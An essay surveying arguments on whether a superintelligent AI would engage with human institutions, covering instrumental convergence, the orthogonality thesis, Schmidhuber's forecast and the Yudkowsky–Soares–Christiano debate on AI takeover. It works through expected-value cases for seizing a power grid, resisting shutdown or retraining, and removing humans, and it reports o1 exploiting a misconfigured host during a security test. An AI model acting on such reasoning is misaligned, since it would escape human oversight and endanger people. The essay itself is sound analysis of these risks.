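# Whether a much more capable AI would take any interest in human societies and their institutions

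## What it would mean for an AI to take an interest in human institutions

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every field. Writers who think such a system may arrive disagree about what it would do with human institutions, the lasting rules and organisations through which people act together, such as markets, states, courts and firms. Some expect that an AI with its own goals would leave institutions alone because it would have no reason to reform, run or replace them. Others reply that the AI's indifference would not protect institutions, because nearly any goal gives an AI reasons to take resources, gain power, trade or work through human law. The disagreement arises partly because "taking an interest" can describe two different relations.

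To separate them, suppose a superintelligent AI pursues only one goal for its own sake, proving as many mathematical theorems as it can. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) reports a similar example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open conjecture, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. This theorem-prover starts with only a rented data centre. What would it want from a parliament, a court and a power company?

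An AI whose final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, is proving theorems would want electricity from the power company. It might want a court judgment against a landlord who had delivered fewer processors than promised. It might also want parliament to grant planning permission for a new power station, or at least not to pass a law ordering the AI's shutdown. The electricity, the judgment and the permission are instrumental goals, which the AI pursues because they help it prove theorems. "Want" here doesn't imply feelings. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, counts any system as intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever its internal machinery, and wanting in that sense is enough here.

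The theorem-prover therefore has an instrumental interest in all three institutions, meaning that it attends to them because doing so serves another goal. It would stop attending to parliaments as soon as they stopped affecting its output of proofs. It has no intrinsic interest, which would mean valuing human societies, or knowledge of them, for their own sake. A historian who would go on reading about the Roman senate with nothing to gain from it has an intrinsic interest in the subject.

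The theorem-proving AI is indifferent to people, meaning that it gives no weight, positive or negative, to what happens to them. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Let *t* be the number of theorems proved and *h* the state of human society. The AI's utility is *U*(*t*, *h*) = *t*. If *t* stays fixed, replacing *h* with any other state *h′*, flourishing or ruined, leaves *U* unchanged. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define indifference in essentially this way, as a utility function that is constant across all the states a given region of the world could be in. But *t* depends on *h*. If the engineers at the power company go on strike, the processors stop and *t* falls, so the AI has reasons to act on human society even though it doesn't value human society in itself.

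### Five things an indifferent AI might do

The theorem-prover could treat an institution in at least five ways while remaining indifferent to it, so its indifference doesn't guarantee that it would leave people alone.

- It could ignore the institution. If it had its own electricity supply and no parliament could reach it, following parliamentary business would cost computing time and yield no theorems.
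- It could use the institution as it stands, by paying the power company's bills and suing the landlord.
- It could reform it. If the grid operator took six years to approve a new connection, the AI might lobby for a bill that cut the wait to six months.
- It could replace it, for instance by building its own grid, or by setting up a private tribunal that settled its contracts faster than the court did. The extreme form is an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize enough power that humans no longer decide how civilisation develops.
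- It could destroy it as a side effect. If the AI covered a country with solar panels and computing halls, the parliament would end because its voters had nowhere to live, although no step of the plan concerned the parliament at all.

Whether an AI buys power, lobbies for quicker connections or seizes the grid depends on what it would gain or lose by each and on how strong it is compared with the people around it. Suppose, for illustration, that it expects to prove 1,000 theorems if it simply buys power and 1,200 if it lobbies. Seizing the grid would yield 5,000 theorems if it succeeded and none if it failed, because the authorities would then switch the AI off. If seizure has a 10 per cent chance of success, its expected yield is 500 theorems, so the AI lobbies. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, the expected yield is 2,500 and the AI seizes the grid. Seizure becomes the better option once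 its chance of success passes 24 per cent. The AI's choice changes at that point even though it never cared about people at all.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, draws the same lesson, that good conduct based on instrumental reasons lasts only as long as those reasons do. His example is an AI that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. The AI would cooperate with humans if that were the best way to calculate more decimals. If it later found itself in a position where destroying humanity would yield more, it would stop cooperating at once.

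Intrinsic interest does not guarantee that an AI would leave human institutions alone either. An AI that valued parliaments for their own sake might rewrite every country's constitution to create better parliaments.

### Would a superintelligence come to care anyway?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, even an AI able to take in all of history and economics would not necessarily find people interesting. Its sole purpose could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a highly intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

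Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and nothing in that skill determines what the ends are. He also thinks people misjudge the matter because the only highly intelligent minds they know are human ones, which resemble each other far more than they resemble most possible minds. An artificial mind need not have even the concerns an alien might share with us. An alien would probably be a product of evolution, and if its species were social, it might resent free-riders or worry about its reputation, which would give it some basis for understanding a court.

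The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not how likely engineers are to build them. Under the thesis, an AI with a deep and lasting curiosity about local government is possible too. Bostrom suspects that an AI that calculates pi would be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare, but the thesis could be true even if he were wrong about that.

The main philosophical objection goes under the name of Immanuel Kant. On the Kantian view some things are worth wanting and others are not, gaining knowledge should change what one wants, and the desires of rational beings will converge as they learn. The theorem-prover's single goal would then not survive its education. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on the publisher's blog, describes one way this could happen. Every rational agent wants knowledge, since knowledge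 helps with any goal. In pursuing it, superintelligences might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and the discovery might lead each of them to give up its old aims. (A reader complained beneath the essay that this is poor Kant scholarship, because Kant's categorical imperative is a purely formal principle that points to no particular end. That may well be fair to Kant, but the idea of convergence can stand without him.)

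Followers of David Hume answer that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some existing desire. They can grant that learning changes many desires. If the theorem-prover learns that the power company is bankrupt, it will stop wanting a contract with the company. But it will still want more theorems, and no further fact about power companies or parliaments will change that.

Hume's theory is contested, and Bostrom avoids depending on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even be built so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Bostrom also borrows an example from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except for those that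 will fall on a Tuesday. The man always prefers agony on a future Tuesday to a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom does not need to dispute that, because the man could still be a superb planner, and planning ability determines how much an agent can get done. Similarly, a Kantian could be right that the theorem-prover is not fully rational, and it could still outmanoeuvre every government on Earth.

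Even if the Kantian view is right and superintelligences converge on the same values, that might not help people much. The Oxford University Press essay itself points out that those values need not be friendly to humans, and that machines built to be friendly might conclude on reflection that humans do not matter. Convergence would lead an AI to value human institutions only if they deserve it by whatever standard the AI discovers, and nobody can check that in advance.

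### Instrumental convergence

Before Bostrom, Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, set out a partial way to predict how a superintelligence would behave even if it could have almost any final goal. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His favourite example is a robot that only wants to play good chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the core of the reasoning, which is that such a robot should try to stay on because it can't play chess when it is off.

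Money could also give an AI a reason to take an interest in human institutions. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot that would benefit from more computing power and from money to buy chess books and hire tutors. When people already hold the resources, Omohundro expects such systems to get them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. Trade is the only peaceful method on that list and the one that benefits most from markets and courts. Omohundro's remedy also depends on institutions. He wants designers to give AI systems cooperative goals and societies to build laws and enforcement for them comparable to those that usually restrain human sociopaths.

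Bostrom generalised the argument and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that a few instrumental goals help with a very wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observes that most adults in modern societies file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They file because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. The example is relevant here because it shows that nearly everyone may deal with an institution even though few people love it.

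Bostrom discusses five convergent goals, each of which would bring the theorem-prover into contact with institutions. Self-preservation is useful because an agent that still exists can go on working, which gives the AI a stake in any law that lets officials switch it off. The AI would also have reason to protect its final goal from change, which Bostrom calls "goal-content integrity". A version of itself that preferred poetry would prove fewer theorems, so a court order to retrain it would be a threat even if the machines kept running. Cognitive enhancement means better reasoning and information, which the AI would seek only as far as they were useful. It might master a parliament's voting procedure while the power-station bill was under debate and never look at it again. Better technology would let it prove more theorems with the same electricity. The last goal is resource acquisition, since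 energy, matter and computing hardware serve almost any purpose, and people and their institutions now control most of what is within easy reach. Bostrom notes in a footnote that humans might be threats to such an agent and certainly are physical resources.

He attaches exceptions to several of these, and one blurs the line between the two kinds of interest. An agent may benefit from changing its own final goals if others can inspect them. Suppose no supplier will sign a contract with the theorem-prover because they all expect it to cheat once it would gain from doing so. It could rewrite itself to value keeping its agreements as an end in itself, and let the suppliers verify the change. An instrumental interest in contracts would then have produced a final goal of honouring them. But humans might not be able to verify such a change in a mind far more capable than their own.

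Critics question whether an AI would pursue something just because it would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that money would serve many of his goals but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI with several final goals might hold back for similar reasons. Thorstad treats it as a further claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds that the leading arguments do not establish this. The theorem-prover has no scruples only because the example gave it none, which makes it close to the most favourable case for the convergence argument. A real AI could be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers or users intended, and still be far less single-minded. Tarsney (2025),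 in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a formal model and finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but doubts how much the claim can predict about the behaviour of an agent whose final goals are unknown.

So the answer depends heavily on the AI and its situation. In each case, the questions are whether the AI would value human societies for their own sake and, if not, whether it would deal with them for other reasons.

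## Schmidhuber's prediction that AIs will move into space and pay people little attention

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, predicts that most advanced AIs will leave Earth and have little to do with the people who remain. He told the journalist Tian Siqi, in Tian's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2024), that he has been saying this since the 1970s, when his mother thought he was crazy. He is best known for long short-term memory, a neural network that learns from long sequences, which he and his student Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997. Google, Apple and others later used it for speech recognition and translation.

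The prediction begins with AIs that choose their own goals. Since 1990 Schmidhuber has worked on what he calls artificial curiosity, in which a program earns reward by inventing experiments that teach it something new about the world. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, he expects many such AIs to improve themselves until they reach the limits of physics and computability. He thinks they will notice that Earth's thin layer of life receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and that space, though hostile to humans, suits robots well. So he predicts they will build self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt and spread through the galaxy and beyond, travelling by radio once transmitters and receivers are in place.

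Schmidhuber told a United Nations summit that AIs will expand "in a way where humans cannot follow", according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). He thinks that if people tried to join them by uploading scans of their brains, the uploaded minds would have to change beyond recognition to compete.

His dates are imprecise. According to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he predicted at a 2016 conference that there would be trillions of robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050 and that AIs would colonise the galaxy a few million years later. A year later he said that colonising the galaxy, which is about 100,000 light-years across, would take only a few hundred thousand years. He was still lecturing on self-replicating machines and the future of the universe in May 2026, according to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026).

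In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, Schmidhuber said AIs "won't really rule us" because they will move into space. In a 2024 talk, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he expected people to keep inventing what he calls luxury jobs, which mostly involve dealing with other people, and not to mind that smarter beings were busy elsewhere. Human institutions such as parliaments and courts would presumably continue too.

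Schmidhuber's conclusion that AIs drawn to space will leave people in peace depends on three further claims: that AIs will attend mostly to beings like themselves, that Earth holds a tiny share of the resources they could use, and that people will be neither rivals nor useful partners to them.

### Attention to one's own kind

Schmidhuber thinks most beings are interested mainly in others like themselves. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he said that politicians are interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs, and that he expected superintelligent AIs to be interested in other superintelligent AIs. He added that people don't kill ants just because people are smarter, and that ants still far outnumber people.

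The rule that we pay most attention to beings like ourselves has large exceptions. People put enormous effort into wheat, cattle, mosquitoes and viruses, none of which resemble them much. Schmidhuber's explanation for the rule works better than the rule itself. He thinks we care about similar beings because we can work with them towards our goals or compete with them. Wheat feeds people and viruses make them ill, so both get attention. By that reasoning, an AI's interest in people would depend on how they could help or harm it, and the gap in intelligence would matter only indirectly.

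The same explanation makes his reassurance less convincing. He told The Hindu that you should fear someone when you share goals and have to fight over them, which is why man's worst enemy is another man. An AI that proves theorems and a family that heats its house have no final goal in common, but both need electricity, and needing the same resource is enough for a conflict. If Bostrom is right about instrumental convergence, AIs and people will have many such needs in common.

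Builders destroy ant nests all the time without endangering ants as a whole, because there are so many other nests in places where nobody wants to build. People have a single global civilisation, so their position is more like that of one nest. Lack of interest also did nothing to protect the many species that, as Schmidhuber concedes, humans have accidentally exterminated, including some they never knew existed.

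The writer Tracy Atkins (2012) had used ants to make a similar point some years earlier, in *Artificial, Intelligent, and Completely Uninterested in You*. He suggests that an AI's interest in humanity might shrink as the gap in intelligence grows. He thinks someone who woke up beside an anthill would move away, and he asks whether the reader has ever helped ants build a better mound. Few people have, but beekeepers did redesign the beehive, with frames that lift out, because they wanted honey. An AI might likewise reform a human institution to get something it wanted, without any fondness for the institution. Moving away would also be harder for an AI than for the person beside the anthill, since its first processors and power lines would be inside human societies.

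### Earth's share of the resources

Schmidhuber's figure for the share of sunlight that reaches Earth is correct. At Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, which is about 150 million kilometres, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with a radius *r* of about 6,400 kilometres, blocks a disc of area π*r*². Its share of the light is therefore (*r*/2*d*)², or about one part in 2.2 billion.

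We can infer little from that share about the period before an AI can reach the rest. The theorem-prover in its rented data centre cannot use any of the light that misses the Earth. To get to the asteroid belt it would need rockets, mines, chip factories and money, and people own nearly all of these.

In Schmidhuber's account, the transition depends on the human economy. He told Tian that a 3D printer can copy some of its own parts, but that a complete copy takes many other machines and a lot of people to manage and repair them. He expects enormous commercial pressure to build a society of machines that can do all of this without human help, because its owners will become very rich. Those owners would need courts to enforce their property rights, so AIs would have a strong instrumental interest in human institutions until they left for space.

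The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo sees the same pressure but expects a much worse outcome. As Rodriguez summarises his view, whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence will gain unprecedented economic and military advantages. He expects AI takeover and human extinction to follow by default, because the AIs could pursue their goals better without people. He doesn't think they would need to hate people for this to happen.

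Schmidhuber also limits his claim to most AIs. In the Scientific American essay, some remain fascinated with life, and elsewhere he speaks of trillions of different AIs. If there were a trillion and only one in a million stayed on Earth, a million would remain, and what happened to human institutions would depend on what those AIs wanted.

Competition makes it less likely that all AIs would leave Earth. Schmidhuber expects AIs to compete intensely. In an early email interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he said that physics and the supply of resources would determine which AIs' goals spread. He also expected users to give AIs many goals that partly conflict with those of humans, and thought attempts to ensure that all AIs would be provably friendly were doomed. In such an ecology, poor habitats fill up as well as rich ones, because later arrivals can take what earlier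 ones passed over. If most AIs went to the asteroid belt and ignored Earth's metals and sunlight, an AI that had done badly in the belt might come back for them.

### Rivals and partners

Schmidhuber calls the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines live off the energy of human brains, the stupidest ever. A brain produces about thirty watts, and keeping a person alive takes much more. He is right that people would be a poor source of energy, but the first AIs to pursue their own goals would probably need people to run the power stations. That need would end once machines could mine, build and repair everything themselves. It is harder to say whether AIs would still find people worth trading with.

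People could remain a threat after they had stopped being useful, because having built one superintelligence, they might build another with different goals. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI would find it easier to take people apart for materials than to monitor them closely enough to prevent this. If AIs care most about other AIs, as Schmidhuber's rule about attention implies, they also have good reason to watch the species that makes them.

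A lot therefore depends on timing. Suppose AIs stop needing people in 2060, and people stop being able to threaten AIs in 2080. For those twenty years, AIs would have a reason to control or remove people and no practical reason to keep them. If the order were reversed, AIs could go straight from relying on people to ignoring them. Schmidhuber gives no argument for expecting this safer order.

### Fascination that fades

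Schmidhuber also told The Hindu that AIs will be "super interested in us and their origins" until they understand life and civilisation. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2018, he said they would then lose interest, as people do in things they understand, and called the result a sort of "protection through lack of interest". According to Teslarati, he said much the same to Elon Musk over several hours of conversation to try to calm Musk's fears.

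The two claims fit together because most AIs would be curious about people only briefly, though a few would stay curious. In Schmidhuber's design, which he explained in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, a curious program is rewarded for learning progress, so it gets no further reward from a subject it has mastered. He said in his 2024 talk that he expects AI scientists to be very interested in how they emerged from human civilisation, which has lasted about 13,000 years, or roughly a millionth of the age of the universe. But he thinks only specialists, the "AI historians", will want to know exactly who published what and when.

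Curiosity of this kind is an intrinsic interest in human societies, so on Schmidhuber's view AIs would have such an interest for a time. If lack of interest is what protects people, they would have no such protection during that time, and AIs would be most interested while they were still on Earth. Curious AIs, as he describes them, learn by doing something and seeing what happens, so their interest could harm people, as medical researchers' interest in mice often harms the mice. An AI that wanted to understand parliaments could read the records of past debates, but it could also cut off a capital's electricity and see how the members voted.

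Someone also has to build curiosity into an AI. Schmidhuber thinks AIs that are free to set their own goals will outdo those that are not, which would make curious AIs common among the most capable. If he is wrong, a superintelligence could resemble the theorem-prover, which would have no fascination with humans but would still seek the asteroids' resources.

### The drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun give a different reason to think AIs would not want to rule people. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and this ability does not supply the goal. Animals have an instinct to survive because natural selection gave them one. Intelligence also helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance, so people tend to confuse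 intelligence with dominance. AI systems have not been through natural selection and had no need to evolve an instinct to survive or to dominate.

Zador and LeCun support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. They conclude that dominance-seeking is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

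This is a good argument against expecting an AI to want power for its own sake, and it is consistent with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. But it leaves out power as a means to other goals. In 2015, a member of the public asked the physicist Stephen Hawking whether an AI would have the drives that evolution gave to living things. Hawking answered, on the Future of Life Institute's website, that a designed AI could in principle have any goals, but that Omohundro's argument about survival and resources would probably still apply to an extremely intelligent one. Even an AI built only to prove theorems would have a reason to prevent a power cut, because it needs electricity to keep working.

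Zador and LeCun also disagree with Schmidhuber about what AIs will be like. They expect machine intelligence to serve whatever goals people set and robots to remain under human command, whereas he expects AIs to set their own goals and compete for survival in rapidly changing niches. If he is right, and trillions of AIs copy themselves and compete for resources, selection will favour those that survive and spread. Zador and LeCun's forecast rests mainly on the claim that AIs have escaped natural selection, which would then no longer be true.

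Even AIs that obeyed people completely would affect human institutions, because governments would use them to draft laws and companies would use them to outbid competitors. Zador and LeCun themselves imagine a third world war in which people command armies of superintelligent robots. Such an army could bring down a state even if the robots wanted nothing for themselves.

### Equilibria among animals

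Some writers on AI risk argue more broadly from biology that when species have conflicting interests, one seldom wipes out or enslaves the other, even when it is much stronger. Far more often they settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander close to their young, which would be easy prey. Zoologists suspect that the wolves keep other predators away and that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. Jellyfish and divers can hurt each other, but moving the dive is easier than clearing the sea of jellyfish. As an example of indifference, most people never think about plankton.

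These writers see no reason why a very capable AI should be an exception to this pattern. Greater capability would make it easier to exterminate people, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them, so the odds of extermination should stay about the same.

The number of peaceful pairs of species is less informative than it looks, because most pairs never want the same thing in the same place. A better sample would be the species that lived on land people wanted for farms and cities, and many of those have done badly. Those who make the argument accept this about rainforest plants and animals.

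Greater capability could also change the odds that an AI would remove people. Suppose an AI would lose 100 units of resources to people's resistance if it tried to remove them, but would give up only 10 units by leaving them the land and energy they use. It would do better to leave them alone. If it became ten times as capable, it would lose only 10 units to their resistance, but it could get ten times as much out of the same land and energy. Leaving people alone would then mean giving up 100 units, so it would remove them. Schmidhuber's point about space matters here too, because the result would be different if the AI had so much elsewhere that a little more hardly mattered to it.

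The biggest difference is that the animals in these examples cannot remake their whole environment. A wolf that would do better without geladas has to live with them because it cannot use the grassland to farm rodents. People protect bees partly because they have no cheap substitute for pollination. A superintelligence might be able to replace anything people provided, and it could change the environment on which any truce depended. Humans have come closer than any other species to remaking their environment, and the accidental extinctions Schmidhuber mentions are one result.

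The peaceful patterns would also affect human institutions differently. An AI that gave people as little attention as they give plankton would not reform or rule anything, though it might still destroy a parliament as a side effect. An AI that wanted to avoid conflict would have to know which territory states would fight for, and it might find a treaty easier than staying constantly on guard. Mutualism could involve the most interference. Its proponents accept that an AI might in effect farm people to preserve whatever benefit they offered, and they compare this with the domestication of cats, which no longer have to spend their days looking for food. Domesticated people might live comfortably too, but if the AI decided where they lived and how they settled their disputes, the arrangement would be an AI takeover.

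## Whether an indifferent AI would spare the Earth

Schmidhuber thinks that an AI with the whole Solar System to use would leave the Earth alone. People who want the fastest possible progress in AI often say so too. In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, answered them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He agrees that the Earth gets a tiny share of the Sun's light, but denies that this gives an AI any reason to let us keep that light.

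### The price of sunlight

Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and asks how much sunlight it would lose by leaving a gap for the Earth. It would lose the one part in 2.2 billion worked out earlier, which Yudkowsky gives as 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰.

He then takes the same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which he puts at $170 billion, and gets $77.18. Arnault would never miss the money, but a stranger who asked him for it shouldn't expect to get it. Arnault will spend $77 on something if he wants it, and we can infer very little from his wealth about whether he does. Even if he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more things than that to spend it on.

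The same reasoning applies to the theorem-proving AI. Suppose a complete sphere lets it prove 10 billion theorems a second. A gap for the Earth would reduce that by about 4.5. Since the AI values only theorems, it has a small reason to close the gap and no reason to leave it open. Owning a thousand other stars would make no difference, because closing the gap would still let it prove those extra theorems.

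Whether the AI leaves the gap depends on *k*, the value it puts on a living Earth as a fraction of the value it puts on everything a complete sphere would produce. It leaves the gap if *k* is greater than 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ and closes it if *k* is smaller. For an indifferent AI, *k* is zero, so it closes the gap however little it gains by doing so. But an AI that cares only slightly about the Earth could have a *k* large enough to save us. Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI for which *k* is zero, and many of his critics think *k* would probably be a little higher.

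Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care, people wouldn't need a large Solar System to be safe. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. The Earth intercepts roughly 200,000 times that much sunlight.

Some readers thought the comparison with Arnault was unfair because people would be asking to keep something they already had. They suggested a different story, in which Arnault takes over a small company whose founder lived on the $77 a year it earned, and she asks him to keep paying her that amount. Most people in his position would probably agree because they think she has some claim on the money, but such claims don't affect what the theorem-prover does.

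Sparing the Earth would also require the AI to give up more than the sunlight that reaches the planet. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares explain why in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page titled *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* Solar collectors closer to the Sun would orbit faster than the Earth, so the AI would have to work to keep a gap between them lined up with the planet. The collectors would also give off infrared heat, which would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. Long before it had built the collectors, the AI might want to boil the oceans to cool its computers.

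Mercury, Venus and Mars probably contain enough material for a Dyson sphere. Spread over a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit, they would form a layer about four millimetres thick.

It is less obvious that an AI would want so much energy. Yudkowsky's answer is partly that companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training on hard problems rewards persistence. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He cites a security test of o1, then OpenAI's newest model. The task was to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text, but the program had failed to start. o1 searched the network, found a badly configured control system on the host machine, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text.

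This is good evidence that training can produce persistence within a task. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would keep collecting energy without limit, since a system that works hard to finish a job may still stop when the job is done. Yudkowsky replies that an AI content with a modest result might still build an unrestrained one to do its work. He also argues that if one company were satisfied with easygoing AIs, another would not be, and that a single AI with large ambitions would be enough to enclose the Sun.

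### Soares's case that indifference kills

Soares made a broader argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) about an AI that is truly indifferent to people and all other sentient life, and that could achieve more of its goals with more resources.

Soares begins with the energy in living things, which is why animals eat them. An AI that burned the biosphere could think faster for a while, or launch its space probes sooner. He recalls, without having rechecked the sum, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day. The Sun and the asteroids offer far more, but the AI can harvest the biosphere as well, and it will if it gets more energy out than it puts in. Even if it left every forest alone, the forests would freeze if it enclosed the Sun.

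By Soares's figure, the biosphere holds about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in ten days. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than half a millisecond. An AI that already controlled the Sun would therefore gain almost nothing by burning the forests. The energy would matter mainly to an AI that still had to get all its power on Earth.

Soares thinks people would be in danger even without any of this, because they might build a rival superintelligence. He expects the AI to find it easier to kill them than to monitor them indefinitely while clever people tried to evade the monitoring.

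Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI risk for many years, disagreed with this in the discussion under the post. He thinks several superintelligent guards for every human being would cost little compared with the energy human bodies use. Another reader pointed out that an established superintelligence could build successors much better than humans could, so nothing humans built would be likely to catch up. A third suggested that the AI could simply destroy human technology, because eight billion people without electricity would not build a superintelligence. (Most of them would starve, since they depend on supply chains that need electricity.)

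These objections leave the rival motive strongest early on, when the AI is only somewhat ahead and guarding against rivals still takes a lot of resources. Even then, only some people and organisations could build a rival. An AI worried about one would have an instrumental interest in the companies that train AI, the factories that make chips and the governments that could pay for both. It would have much less reason to take an interest in institutions that couldn't help build a rival, such as a village court.

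Soares accepts that an AI would spare people if it liked having them around, just as people have kept some horses they no longer need. But he doesn't think anyone knows how to build such an AI. He thinks making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, replied at length under Soares's post. He agreed that an AI takeover might well kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer 50 per cent than 99. He mainly objected that Soares had not tried to estimate how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

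Most of that gain would be time. An AI that built industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill a great many people, which Christiano thinks is more likely and more important than the Dyson sphere. He guessed that slowing down enough to keep the Earth livable would delay the AI by about a month rather than a year, or perhaps by only hours or days if progress were as explosive as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. He called the extra energy from the biosphere a rounding error. He also thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion by using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

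A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most societies would spend much more than that on many goals, including the environment, the welfare of aliens, the good treatment of fictional characters and respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI had even one concern of this kind for the civilisation that made it, that concern would outweigh everything it could gain by killing people. In the earlier formula, sparing us takes between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹ of the AI's resources, and *k* only has to be larger than that. A slight wish for people to be dead would be just as decisive in favour of killing them.

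Christiano thinks the argument should be about whether an AI would care even slightly about humans, a question Soares had mostly set aside. He expects preferences to form messily, and sees many ways an AI could come to care a little about the people who created and dealt with it. He knows of no intelligent system that could be relied on not to care at all. He could imagine arguments that lowered the chance of an AI caring a little to 50 per cent, but not to 10 per cent.

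He also thinks an AI might spare people as part of a bargain. Humans elsewhere in the universe who kept control of their AIs could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has defeated humanity, and reward it if it treats its simulated humans kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind, and kindness would take very few of its resources. Christiano also finds a related idea persuasive, that distant agents who reason alike might each do best by giving some weight to what the others value, even though they can never communicate.

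He still thought mass death was quite likely, for three other reasons.

- AIs might fight each other. A lead of a few days gains the AIs almost nothing as a group, but it could give one of them a much larger share of everything, and an AI at war might need whatever people had. Christiano thought this the likeliest way for humanity to die after a takeover.
- An AI that was not yet very powerful might kill many people while it was taking over, for example by carrying out threats, or because it had no gentler way to make sure they couldn't stop it.
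- An AI might want something other than as many resources as possible. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, or be too impatient to wait a month, or simply dislike people.

He thought each of these was more likely than an AI killing people incidentally because it didn't care about them at all. A slight preference for human survival would do little to protect people in a war. If sparing them lowered an AI's chance of winning by one per cent, the AI would be giving up a hundredth of what it hoped to win instead of a billionth, and *k* would have to be at least ten million times larger for it to spare them.

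### Soares's rejoinders

Soares admitted that he hadn't thought much about these questions, and said his post was only meant to collect the basic arguments. He doubted there would be long fights over resources, because he expected a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. He thought the idea of cooperation between distant agents was confused.

He conceded that an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expected it to replace actual people with a version it liked better, which he counted as killing them. People who decided to preserve nature might likewise alter it a great deal, perhaps to end the suffering of wild animals. This is a serious problem for Christiano's argument. A preference worth a trillionth of the AI's resources is enough to keep us alive only if it is a preference about us, and *k* might instead apply to something similar to humans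 that the AI could make.

Soares also found it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He allowed that humanity might get a small future, on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, but he cared much more about what happens to the rest of the universe. Shulman objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed, so nobody should, without good evidence, tell them that death is almost certain. Soares answered that the ways he could see for humanity to continue after a takeover looked like death to him.

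### What a month costs

Christiano's estimate of the loss from a month's delay can be compared with published figures on the expansion of the universe. As space expands, distant galaxies pass permanently out of reach, so an AI that wanted to settle as many as possible would lose some by waiting. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion each year, which works out to about one part in 60 billion, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, each month.

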